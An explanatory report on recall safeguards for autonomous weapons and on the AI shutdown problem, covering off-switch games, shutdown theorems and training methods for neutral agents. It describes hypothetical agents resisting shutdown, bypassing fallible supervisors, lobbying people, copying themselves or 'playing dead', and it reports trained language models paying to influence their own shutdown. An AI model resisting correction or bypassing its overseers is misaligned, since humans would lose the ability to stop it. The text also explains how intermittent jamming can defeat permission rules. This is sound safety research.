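The failure-rate limits do not apply to every mine. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these mechanisms if they fence, mark and watch the area, and clear the mines before they leave. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need the mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", with no set failure rate. Governments could delay compliance for older stocks by up to nine years, and the protocol does not cover anti-ship mines. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

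The same idea would suit a drone. If it flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its warhead goes inert after 15 minutes, it can do no harm more than 25 kilometres from its launch point in still air, even if an enemy jams it completely. A shorter timer reduces that distance but also rules out distant targets. A timer cannot respond to new information, so mistakes discovered while the warhead is live go uncorrected. These include most of the mistakes that matter, because an attack drone does its damage within minutes. Self-deactivation can replace recall for a weapon that might otherwise stay dangerous for years, but for one that strikes a few minutes after launch, it mainly limits how far away a mistake can happen.

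### Permissions that shrink at once and return slowly

All these defaults treat a link as either working or lost, but real links cut in and out. In August 2026 Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed a rule for such cases in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. Each weapon has a set of actions that its software may carry out without fresh human input. When the link, the navigation or the sensors deteriorate, the weapon should immediately lose the permissions that depended on them. It should regain them only after good evidence has persisted for some time, a separate source has confirmed that evidence, or an operator has given new input.

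Oktenli worries about a weapon that regains permission to attack as soon as one reading looks good. An enemy could then influence when the weapon is free to fire by switching a jammer on and off. Even without an enemy, a signal that hovers around the threshold would make the weapon alternate between attacking and holding back. Oktenli also wants each permission tied to the evidence behind it, so that an approval for one target track lapses if the track changes. Testers would plot second by second what the weapon was allowed to do during a simulated attack.

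Some civilian systems already work this way. *GATE-DT* (2026) describes control software for online retail that cut a system's authority within 24 to 61 milliseconds of detecting a disruption and took 56 to 118 seconds to restore it after the disruption ended. An AI-run solar telescope in *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) does the reverse. It drops to a simpler mode after three failed calls to its remote language model and returns to full operation after one successful call. This is reasonable for a telescope, which loses a few observations at worst if it returns too early, but on a weapon it would be the fault that Oktenli describes.

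One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously to protect targets under the jammer. Oktenli replies that keeping full permissions on bad evidence does not defeat the jamming, and that a weapon could lose permission to attack but still navigate, watch, relay data or go home. The weapon would then still be useful, but the targets under the jammer would still be safe from it. Oktenli would let the weapon attack some kinds of target if several onboard sensors agree, but it would then be attacking those targets when no recall signal can reach it.

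Slow recovery may help the jammer. Suppose a weapon needs 30 uninterrupted seconds of good signal before it may attack again. An enemy who jams for one second in every 30 can deny it permission indefinitely while transmitting only about 3% of the time. Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. A designer could count good seconds over a longer period and tolerate short gaps, but this would sometimes restore permission too early.

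The part of the rule that cuts authority quickly can also fail, depending on what triggers it. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rule of this type for AI agents. The rule combines estimates of trust, stability and risk into a score, which maps onto six levels of authority. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, authority falls at once to the level the score supports. The agent needs three good readings in a row to gain a level. The researchers ran the rule on 100 simulated histories, each with 20 steps of degraded conditions, and compared it with a rule that waits for three readings before either raising or lowering authority.

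When conditions collapsed suddenly, the quick rule cut authority in the same step, two steps sooner than the slower rule. When the same decline took between 5 and 20 steps, the quick rule mostly failed to react. Agents then held more authority than their score supported for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps on average, against about 10 under the slower rule. The quick rule missed these declines because it reacts only when the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step. An agent whose score slides from 0.60 to 0.15 in five steps of 0.09 therefore stays at level 3 when it should fall to level 0.

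The data were synthetic, and the researchers had chosen the thresholds without tuning them. The weakness would still be easy to exploit on a real weapon, since an enemy could turn up a jammer gradually. Oktenli's version avoids it if each permission depends on a fixed minimum, such as a signal strength below which the weapon may not attack, because a slow decline will cross that minimum too.

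## When does a goal-directed system have reason to let itself be switched off?

A stop order can get through jamming and pass every check, yet still fail if the machine that receives it decides whether to obey. Once the receiver on a test rocket accepts a valid "terminate" order, it fires the charges, and nothing on board compares the order with the purpose of the flight. A goal-directed system, by contrast, chooses its actions by predicting how well each would serve some goal. If it can also predict that people may switch it off, and can affect whether they do, it will take shutdown into account when it plans, as it would any other event.

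Researchers who study this problem describe the system as an agent with beliefs and preferences. An agent prefers one outcome to another if it reliably picks the first when it could have either, whether or not it has feelings. Current AI systems may not fit this description well. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a rule for ranking outcomes and choosing the best. The results below apply to a real system only to the extent that it behaves like such an agent.

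### Staying on as a means to an end

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, sums up why a machine might protect itself from being switched off as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and it expects a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose disabling the switch first causes a delay that spoils 2% of deliveries. The robot then succeeds 98% of the time, so it disables the switch. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, and almost any other goal would lead to the same choice.

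The robot also has to know about the switch and be able to reach it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts this case with MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that does not know people can shut it down and cannot stop them. Its operators can shut it down whatever its goals are. A more capable agent might copy itself to another server, block access to its power supply or threaten its operators. An agent is shutdownable if it shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause the order. A corrigible agent also tolerates correction, does not deceive its overseers and keeps the means of correction working.

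The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument shows only that staying on would help with many goals. Agents have several goals and may not pursue one if doing so harms the others. He compares this with money, which would help people get most of what they want, though most people don't rob banks for it. The coffee robot's choice can change for the same reason. If it counts overriding its owner as a loss worth a tenth of a delivery, disabling the switch scores 0.88 and leaving it alone scores 0.90. The robot still has an incentive to stay on, but whether it acts on that incentive depends on its other goals and how much weight it gives them.

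### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a goal that would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch working. They gave the robot the goal of doing whatever is best for a particular person, and left it unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off; or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. If the action goes ahead, both get U, a value the person knows and the robot does not. If the robot ends up off, both get 0.

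Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with a probability of 0.6 and -10 with a probability of 0.4. Its options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (-10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a person who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring does better because the person allows a good action and blocks a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. The advantage is small when the robot is nearly certain. A robot that was 99% sure of the +10 would get 9.8 on average by acting and 9.9 by deferring.

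The robot must also believe that the person's choice depends on whether the action is good. If a coin toss decided whether it shut down, deferring would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2, so the robot would do better to act. The coffee robot disables its switch because it treats shutdown as a 10% risk that, like the coin toss, carries no information about whether the delivery is a good idea.

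The theorem concerns a robot that already has the right goal and lacks only the details. It gives a robot with some other goal no reason to defer, and engineers have so far found it difficult to make AI systems want what people want. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the robot must also lose nothing by asking. In the example, deferring beats acting by 4, so a robot that lost more than 4 by waiting for an answer would act without one. A machine with only seconds to act could easily lose that much.

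The game has only one round, and the person is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. The single round may be the less serious simplification, since Carey and Everitt (2023) argue in *Human Control* that one round can represent any moment in a longer sequence at which the system could shut down, and that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction.

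### Supervisors who make mistakes

If the person errs at a rate e in either direction, some good actions get blocked and some bad ones get through. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 - e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (-10) = 6 - 10e.

Deferring has a higher expected value than acting, which is worth 2, only if the person's chance of erring, e, is below 0.4. That is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot inclined to act will defer only to someone it thinks is less likely to err than itself. If it were 99% sure of the +10, it would bypass anyone it expected to err more than 1% of the time.

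Sometimes a robot should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead an overconfident machine to ignore a competent adult, because the decision depends on the machine's own estimate of how often the person makes mistakes, and that estimate may also be wrong.

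People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The researchers model this by setting the chance of a wrong decision at

1 / (1 + exp(|U| / β)),

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 5, the person decides wrongly 45% of the time when the action is worth 1 or -1, and 12% of the time when it is worth 10 or -10.

In the researchers' calculations, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. More uncertainty than that strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of available actions. Designers therefore cannot fix the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

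Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot needs only five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, its average gain G if good, its average harm H if bad, the chance a that the person allows a good action, and the chance s that the person stops a bad one. Deferring is worth

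p × a × G - (1 - p) × (1 - s) × H.

(The printed theorem has s where its proof has 1 - s; the proof is right.) With p = 0.6, G = H = 10 and a = s = 1 - e, this gives 6 - 10e again.

Subtracting the value of acting at once from the value of deferring to the supervisor leaves the harm that correct refusals prevent, minus the benefit that mistaken refusals lose. In the example this is 4s - 6(1 - a). A supervisor who approves everything has a = 1 and s = 0, which gives zero, so the robot has no reason to bypass that supervisor. A supervisor who stops every bad action but also refuses 70% of the good ones gives 4 - 4.2 = -0.2, so the robot has a reason to bypass this one and act alone, even though the supervisor is a real safeguard.

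### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. A machine with better sensors may know a great deal that its supervisor does not, so Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

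| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses because the payoff is equally likely to be +3 or -5, and a person with version 2.0 agrees because it is equally likely to be -1 or +5. The average payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Running the older code yields 1 on average. Asking about the newer code yields 2.5 on average, because a person with version 1.0 refuses and a person with version 2.0 agrees. The plan averages 1.75 overall, and no other plan does better. The assistant therefore bypasses the person in half of all cases, even though both reason perfectly and want the same thing.

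If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, it could defer every time. The person would then run the code only when it matched the computer, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to communicate only part of what it knows can defer less than one that can't communicate.

Giving the person more information can also make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. The general rule covers only the extremes. If the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer, and if the assistant knows everything the person knows, it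 never needs to.

These bypasses raise the average payoff because the assistant shares the person's goal. An assistant with a different goal might skip the same question, and a supervisor watching it would have trouble telling the two assistants apart.

### A confident machine and an unreliable answer

Neth argues that deference has no guarantee even in the original game, where the person knows everything. In the main example, an AI assistant called Rob is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the hotel's value to her lies somewhere between -10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with a probability of ε, because she misspeaks or deceives herself or because the line is bad, asking is worth

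0.9 × (1 - ε) × 45 - 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 - 41ε.

Rob therefore does better to book without asking once ε passes about 1.2%.

Rob could also hear the answer first and then decide freely. That is never worse than booking at once, but it is not deference, because a machine that decides this way can treat an order to stop as useful information and carry on. Suppose ε is 2% and Alice says no. There is an 84% chance that she dislikes the hotel, but in that case booking it costs her only 5 on average. In the other 16% of cases, it gains her 45. Booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, so Rob books.

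The 1.2% limit depends on which mistakes Alice makes. Neth assumes she is equally likely to misjudge a hotel worth 90 to her and one worth 1. If her errors follow the formula from the original paper with β = 5, she errs about 6% of the time, yet asking her is worth about 40.2, slightly more than booking outright, because most of her mistakes concern hotels she barely likes or barely dislikes. This makes Neth's example less alarming but does not restore the guarantee, since if Rob were more confident, asking Alice would be worthwhile only if she were more reliable.

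Rob may also not value learning. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, but the proof assumes an agent that maximises average value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. Exact revision is often too hard to compute, so a real machine would have to approximate it and might well know that it could make mistakes. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may also turn down information because it might be misled.

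The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down what people want. If answers can mislead, designers have to give the robot the right starting beliefs instead, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related result that, with an imperfectly rational person, a robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain what the person wants. It is still not known whether designers can build in starting beliefs that favour deferring.

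Neth's argument refutes the guarantee but does not show that refusals would be common. A robot might defer nearly every time. But some actions cannot be undone, so one refusal to ask would be enough to cause lasting harm. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a machine's plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange.

### Agents that care whether someone presses the button

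The off-switch game starts with a robot that wants to help. Thornley asks what happens with agents in general, whatever their goals. The agent faces a shutdown button that somebody may press. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it, and each choice affects only the probability of a press. The first theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
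2. It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what would follow each action and choosing accordingly.
3. It does not mind tampering with the button as such. It judges the choice by what happens next.
4. Moving probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. Its preferences are consistent: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
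6. It prefers a higher chance of the outcome that it likes better.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers to stay on, and to cause it if it prefers shutdown. Suppose the agent rates staying on at 100 and shutdown at 40, and the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the press and 90% if it tries to cause it. Its expected rating is then 70 for leaving the button alone, 94 for trying to prevent the press and 46 for trying to cause it. If the two ratings are swapped, the expected rating is 94 for trying to cause the press and 46 for trying to prevent it. The theorem requires only an order of preference, not numerical ratings.

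An agent that ranked staying on and shutting down equally would have no reason to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley's second theorem shows how easily such a tie is broken. For example, an agent that discovers facts may have a short run before shutdown or a long one. In either case it finds between zero and five facts and prefers more to fewer. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and at most six can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. The theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes, and one proposed remedy is to train agents that cannot.

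The first theorem also assumes that an agent loses nothing by tampering. A third theorem covers agents that must give something up to tamper. An agent that would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one is also willing to give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown before the next period. Most useful work requires this kind of patience, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more to control the button.

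The theorems do not prove that any existing system meets their conditions. Thornley offers them mainly as a guide for designers, who can be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. The third condition in the list seems easiest to violate, because designers could train the agent to dislike tampering.

### Goals that training does not settle

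Training may not settle which goal an agent ends up with. In CoinRun, a video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. In training, an agent would have earned full reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the end.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) applied this to shutdown in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Their agent reaches a situation unlike anything in its training, where it can shut down or carry on. It receives the reward for shutting down only once, but carrying on leads to states it can revisit, with a reward each time.

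Suppose an agent values reward in each period at 90% of the same reward one period earlier, so staying in one place forever is worth ten times the reward for a single period there. If its goal gives 20 for shutdown and 1 for each period in a place where it can stay, shutdown is worth 20 and staying is worth 10. Swapping the two rewards gives a goal under which shutdown is worth 1 and staying is worth 200. Training covered neither outcome, so both goals fit it equally well. If there are n places where the agent can stay, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that favour staying on, so at least n out of every n + 1 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such places, that is at least 90% of goals.

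To turn this share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal at all and that training picks it at random from those that fit. They also assume that the agent is patient, that no reward is negative and that the new situation doesn't lead to any state the agent met in training. They list these as simplifications for later work to relax.

The last assumption makes the new situation very different from training, and smaller changes can be much safer. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies agents that already shut down reliably in one setting and are moved to a similar one. If every nearly optimal agent shuts down within some average number of steps in the first setting, then in a close enough second setting it takes at most one more step on average, provided the standard for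 "nearly optimal" is twice as strict there. The paper also gives a limit on how fast the chance of shutdown can fall for systems such as language models when their inputs change slightly.

An exception, called "playing dead", can occur when a tiny change creates a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that the agent can leave. An agent that used to shut down may enter that state instead. A test that checks only whether the machine looks switched off would not detect the difference.

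Gunter and colleagues also count an agent as safe if it resists for a while and shuts down later. That standard would not help in the last ten seconds of a drone's attack. Carey and Everitt set a stricter one, under which the agent stops whenever people tell it to, makes sure they give the order whenever continuing would do more harm than good, and never causes harm by stopping.

### What a request to stop tells the agent

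In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to how others use these theorems. Thorstad disputes the claim that it is difficult to build a competent agent that will stop when asked in cases where its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Thorstad accepts the proofs and most of the assumptions, and expects opponents of the claim to agree that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. This is a large concession for recall in general, because a drone or a payment program can do serious harm without threatening humanity.

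One objection is that a request to shut down is evidence of danger. Suppose an agent believes that carrying on is worth 10, apart from a 0.1% chance of a disaster worth -1,000. Carrying on is worth about 9 on average, so the agent prefers to carry on. It also believes that people would ask it to stop in 90% of the cases where disaster is coming and in 1% of the others. If they ask, the chance of disaster rises to about 8% and carrying on is worth about -73, so the agent prefers to stop. Thornley's first theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will help bring about the shutdown.

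The agent responds this way only if it counts the disaster as a loss. An agent that values only the discovery of facts would treat the same request mainly as evidence that people dislike its methods. The agent must also trust the request, and Neth's Rob shows how a confident agent can hear "no" and go ahead. Even a trusted request has no effect until the agent receives it, so an agent that expects an unwelcome order may do better to make sure nobody can send it.

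Thorstad's second objection is that an agent may care about honouring requests for its own sake. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told to. An agent like that violates Thornley's third assumption, because it does mind tampering with the button after someone has asked it to stop.

Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. The aversion might be too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block the button could still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the signal. It might also be too weak to hold when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. An agent that counts tampering as a loss of 1,000 would still tamper for a gain of 1,001. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law paper, cites Benavoli,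 Facchini and Zaffalon for the view that the penalty for evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than the value of any task.

Thorstad answers that designers need to train in this aversion only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore people's pleas, which Thornley has not shown. He adds that the dog is sometimes disobedient too, but would never eat its owner. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who treats the theorem as proof of coming disaster. It is less reassuring about recall, because the owner can usually take the thing out of the dog's mouth if it disobeys. Someone who relies on a stop command as the last safeguard has no such fallback, so they need positive evidence that the agent will comply, not just the absence of proof that it will refuse.

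Thorstad's third objection is to the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits it. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will probably not steal it, even if nobody taught them a rule about albino snakes, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. If every goal that fitted their experience were equally likely, they would have at most a one-half chance of walking away, and that chance would fall with each new thing they could do with the snake. Language models also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, though imperfectly.

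This is the strongest of the three objections, and Krakovna and Kramar themselves called the random choice a simplification. Without that assumption, their count of goals is still correct, but the probability depends on how strongly training favours goals that lead the agent to accept shutdown. If training makes one such goal w times as likely as each of its n rivals, the chance that the agent shuts down is w / (w + n). With nine rivals, that is 10% when w is 1, 50% when w is 9 and 90% when w is 81. Neither the theorem nor the snake gives a value for w, and researchers can estimate it only by testing trained systems.

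## Can AI systems be designed and trained to stop when told?

An agent that would rather keep running has a reason to interfere with its off switch, so most designs for shutdownable agents try to remove that preference or outweigh it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. It should pursue its normal goal unless somebody presses the button, and then shut down. It should neither prevent the press nor cause it, and any helpers or successors it builds should obey shutdown commands too. None of the designs they examined met all these requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

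### Compensating the agent for shutdown

One early design, utility indifference, comes from Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*. Armstrong imagined guarding an AI with explosives and a person whose finger rests on the detonator. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it did not care whether the explosives went off. To make the agent indifferent, designers add a payment to its score whenever somebody presses the button:

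payment = (best expected score without the press) − (best expected score after the press).

A simulated car factory in Holtman (2020), *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, illustrates why the compensating reward has to be exact. The agent can build ten cars in each step. A petrol car earns it 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and costs it 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. Pressing the button therefore cuts the most the agent can earn from 20 points a step to 10. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button later. If each round of lobbying delays the press by 0.6 of a step, the agent lobbies, because it gives up one car worth 2 points and gains about 0.6 × (20 − 10) = 6.

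Holtman then varied the reward for each electric car built after the press. At 2 points, the agent earns 20 a step before or after the press and stops lobbying. At 2.5 points, it lobbies for an earlier press. People would have to set the right figure before starting the agent, because it could lobby over any figure left until later. Under utility indifference, the agent calculates the figure itself when the press happens.

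An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep the button working. If a wire corrodes and repairing it takes as long as building one petrol car, the factory agent loses 2 points by repairing it and gains nothing. It will also build a helper that ignores the button if that helper takes slightly fewer resources to build. The minus sign in the formula is also a problem. A LessWrong article, also called *Utility indifference*, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found a flaw in this version. One danger is that an agent could make shutdown look worse than it really is when the payment is calculated. It would then be better off after a press than before, so it would want one.

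In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making shutdown the agent's goal and having it do useful work to reach that goal. Soares and colleagues raised the worry that such an agent will manipulate people into switching it off, as the factory agent does when an electric car earns 2.5 points. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. An agent that stops too readily is less dangerous than one that will not stop, but it might do something alarming to get itself shut down.

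### Interruptions during training

Agents that learn by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions without understanding what an off switch does. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for its next job in one workshop, but people stop it there half the time, and it then gets 0. If the robot learns with a rule called SARSA, which uses the action it actually took next, it will value that workshop at 5 and learn to choose a workshop worth 6 where nobody stops it. If it learns with Q-learning, which uses the best action it could have taken next, it will value the first workshop at 10 however often people intervene.

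In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described off-policy learners, such as Q-learning, as safely interruptible and showed how to modify SARSA to make it so too. As Gunter and colleagues explain, the method treats an interruption as the agent's own choice of action rather than an event in its environment. This keeps interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. It gives much less assurance about an agent that already understands its stop button and can plan to avoid it.

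### Helpers and successors

Holtman's main contribution is a safety layer that modifies the agent's reward function. Holtman proves that an agent with this layer meets all the requirements in *Corrigibility*, including the one about helpers and successors, and a further requirement. The agent also has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which partly answers the objection that indifferent agents neglect their safety equipment.

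The proof covers "non-hostile universes". An attacker with enough power can break the layer, and Holtman leaves open how an agent should behave after that. This is a serious gap for military systems, because their enemies will try to break it. The simulated agent predicts the future perfectly by running a copy of its own small universe, and it has a reward function that engineers can write down and edit. Current language models have neither perfect prediction nor a reward function of that kind. Holtman later described an agent that meets every requirement on the list and is still less corrigible than people would want, so the list may be incomplete.

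### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, scores an agent separately on five things, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the lower items can never outweigh obedience.

For example, if the task is worth between −10 and 10 points and the five weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, waiting for approval scores +100 and acting without it scores −100. An agent that acts without approval therefore loses 200 points and can gain at most 190 in return (120 on truthfulness, 50 on side effects and 20 on the task), so it always ends up worse off. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an agent that maximises such a score always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth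 and then does the task as well as these rules allow. Unlike the results for the off-switch game, this result does not depend on how reliable the supervisor is or on what the agent and supervisor each know.

Such an agent asks a human before every action, which limits how many machines one person can look after. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, always asking earned an average of 1, compared with 1.75 for the best plan.

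A real agent would have to learn the five scores from examples, and would make mistakes. Nayebi bounds the chance that it breaks a safety rule by

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error),

where the three Δs are the margins by which safe behavior wins. With the weights above, and one further constant set at 0.5, the margins are 10, 50 and 5, and the first bracket comes to 0.32. If the agent plans perfectly and its learned total is never wrong by more than 0.1 points, the chance of a violation is at most 12.8%. If the total can be wrong by 1 point, the bound is 128%, which guarantees nothing. The learned score would have to be accurate to about a thousandth of the weight on obedience, in every possible situation. Larger weights do not solve this by themselves, because they magnify errors in the learned scores as well.

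For work that takes many rounds, the theorem also requires every margin to exceed 2Sγ / (1 − γ). S is the sum of the first four weights plus the most the task can add, and γ is the value the agent puts on a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. One margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, and S is always more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that discounts the future this steeply would hardly plan at all. The theorem as printed therefore does not cover patient agents, which have the most reason to resist shutdown.

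Nayebi also proves two impossibility results. No single reward function can meet all the requirements in *Corrigibility* in every environment where the agent can get more reward by rewriting its own reward than by working honestly, and where some catastrophes increase its reward. The one-round guarantee for the five-part score comes from a game where the agent can only act, wait or switch itself off, so it cannot rewrite its reward.

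The other result is that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. For any program, someone could build an agent that waits for the program to finish and then does something forbidden. A checker that judged every such agent correctly could also tell whether any program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. This limit on checking applies to arbitrary agents, such as one that an attacker has rewritten, and does not rule out proofs about particular designs. An inspector can also efficiently check a limited number of an agent's steps. Nayebi has in mind the length of current safety tests, which run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

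### Preferences only between courses of equal length

Thornley proposes getting around the shutdown theorems by training agents that cannot rank every pair of outcomes. Such an agent prefers one outcome to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It would rather find four facts than three before a shutdown at noon, but it has no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight, however many more facts it would find by midnight. "No preference" here describes the agent's behavior, which is to choose at random.

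Thornley proves that such an agent, if it also meets some other conditions, will be neutral, meaning that it never accepts lower scores to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. Suppose an agent summarizing a legal case has a 65% chance of being shut down after 60,000 steps, when its summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down after 110,000 steps, when it would score 9. The agent can raise the chance of the later shutdown to 75%, but the effort lowers the summary's score by two points in either case. Its average score would still rise from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary agent makes the effort. A neutral agent declines because the score would be lower at each shutdown time, falling from 3 to 1 at the earlier one and from 9 to 7 at the later one.

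Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward to train this pattern. The agent attempts the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts. On attempt i, its reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length of run, and k is the number of lengths available. The agent's score is c, and m is the highest score possible in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run. The first factor reduces the reward for repeating a choice. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths to choose from, an agent that has picked the long run three times in a row has its fourth reward multiplied by 0.85 if it picks the long run again and by 1.17 if it switches. The agent can't take turns between the lengths because it can't remember what it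 picked before. Thornley and colleagues prove that it does best by choosing each length half the time and then scoring as high as possible in the time available.

They tested the reward on simple agents in a single small grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids of up to five by five squares and tested them on 200 others. The agent moves around collecting coins until it is shut down, and can step on a button that delays the shutdown. Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses between two run lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

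Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 on neutrality, and 0.67 or 0.64 on usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. With the new reward, they scored 0.75 or 0.77 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness. The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who think choosing at random may have kept the agents from memorising the training grids. If an agent behaved the same way in every grid, a neutrality of 0.75 would still mean a quite lopsided choice, with one length chosen about 79% of the time.

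The April version of the paper also reported a neutrality of 0.96 for a language model. An October 2026 update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* explains that this score was partly due to the order of the options. The researchers shuffled the options and repeated the experiment on four larger models. They also gave the models 500 choices like the one involving the legal summary, in which a fully neutral model would never give anything up to influence its shutdown.

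| Model | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward | Paid to influence shutdown, ordinary reward | Paid to influence shutdown, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94% | 75% |

All four models still scored at least 0.99 for usefulness. They learned to choose randomly between shutdown times when the question resembled their training, but this carried over only weakly to choices about whether to give something up to influence the shutdown. When influencing it would gain them little, they did so in 45% to 73% of cases, down from between 71% and 93%. Two of the models fell below 50%, which more random choices alone would not explain.

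Neutrality also has a limitation that better training would not fix. A neutral agent won't give anything up to disable its off switch, but it may disable the switch if doing so helps with the task. When an action both improved the work and changed the shutdown time, the trained models still took it in 95% to 100% of cases, as a neutral agent should.

### The cost in performance

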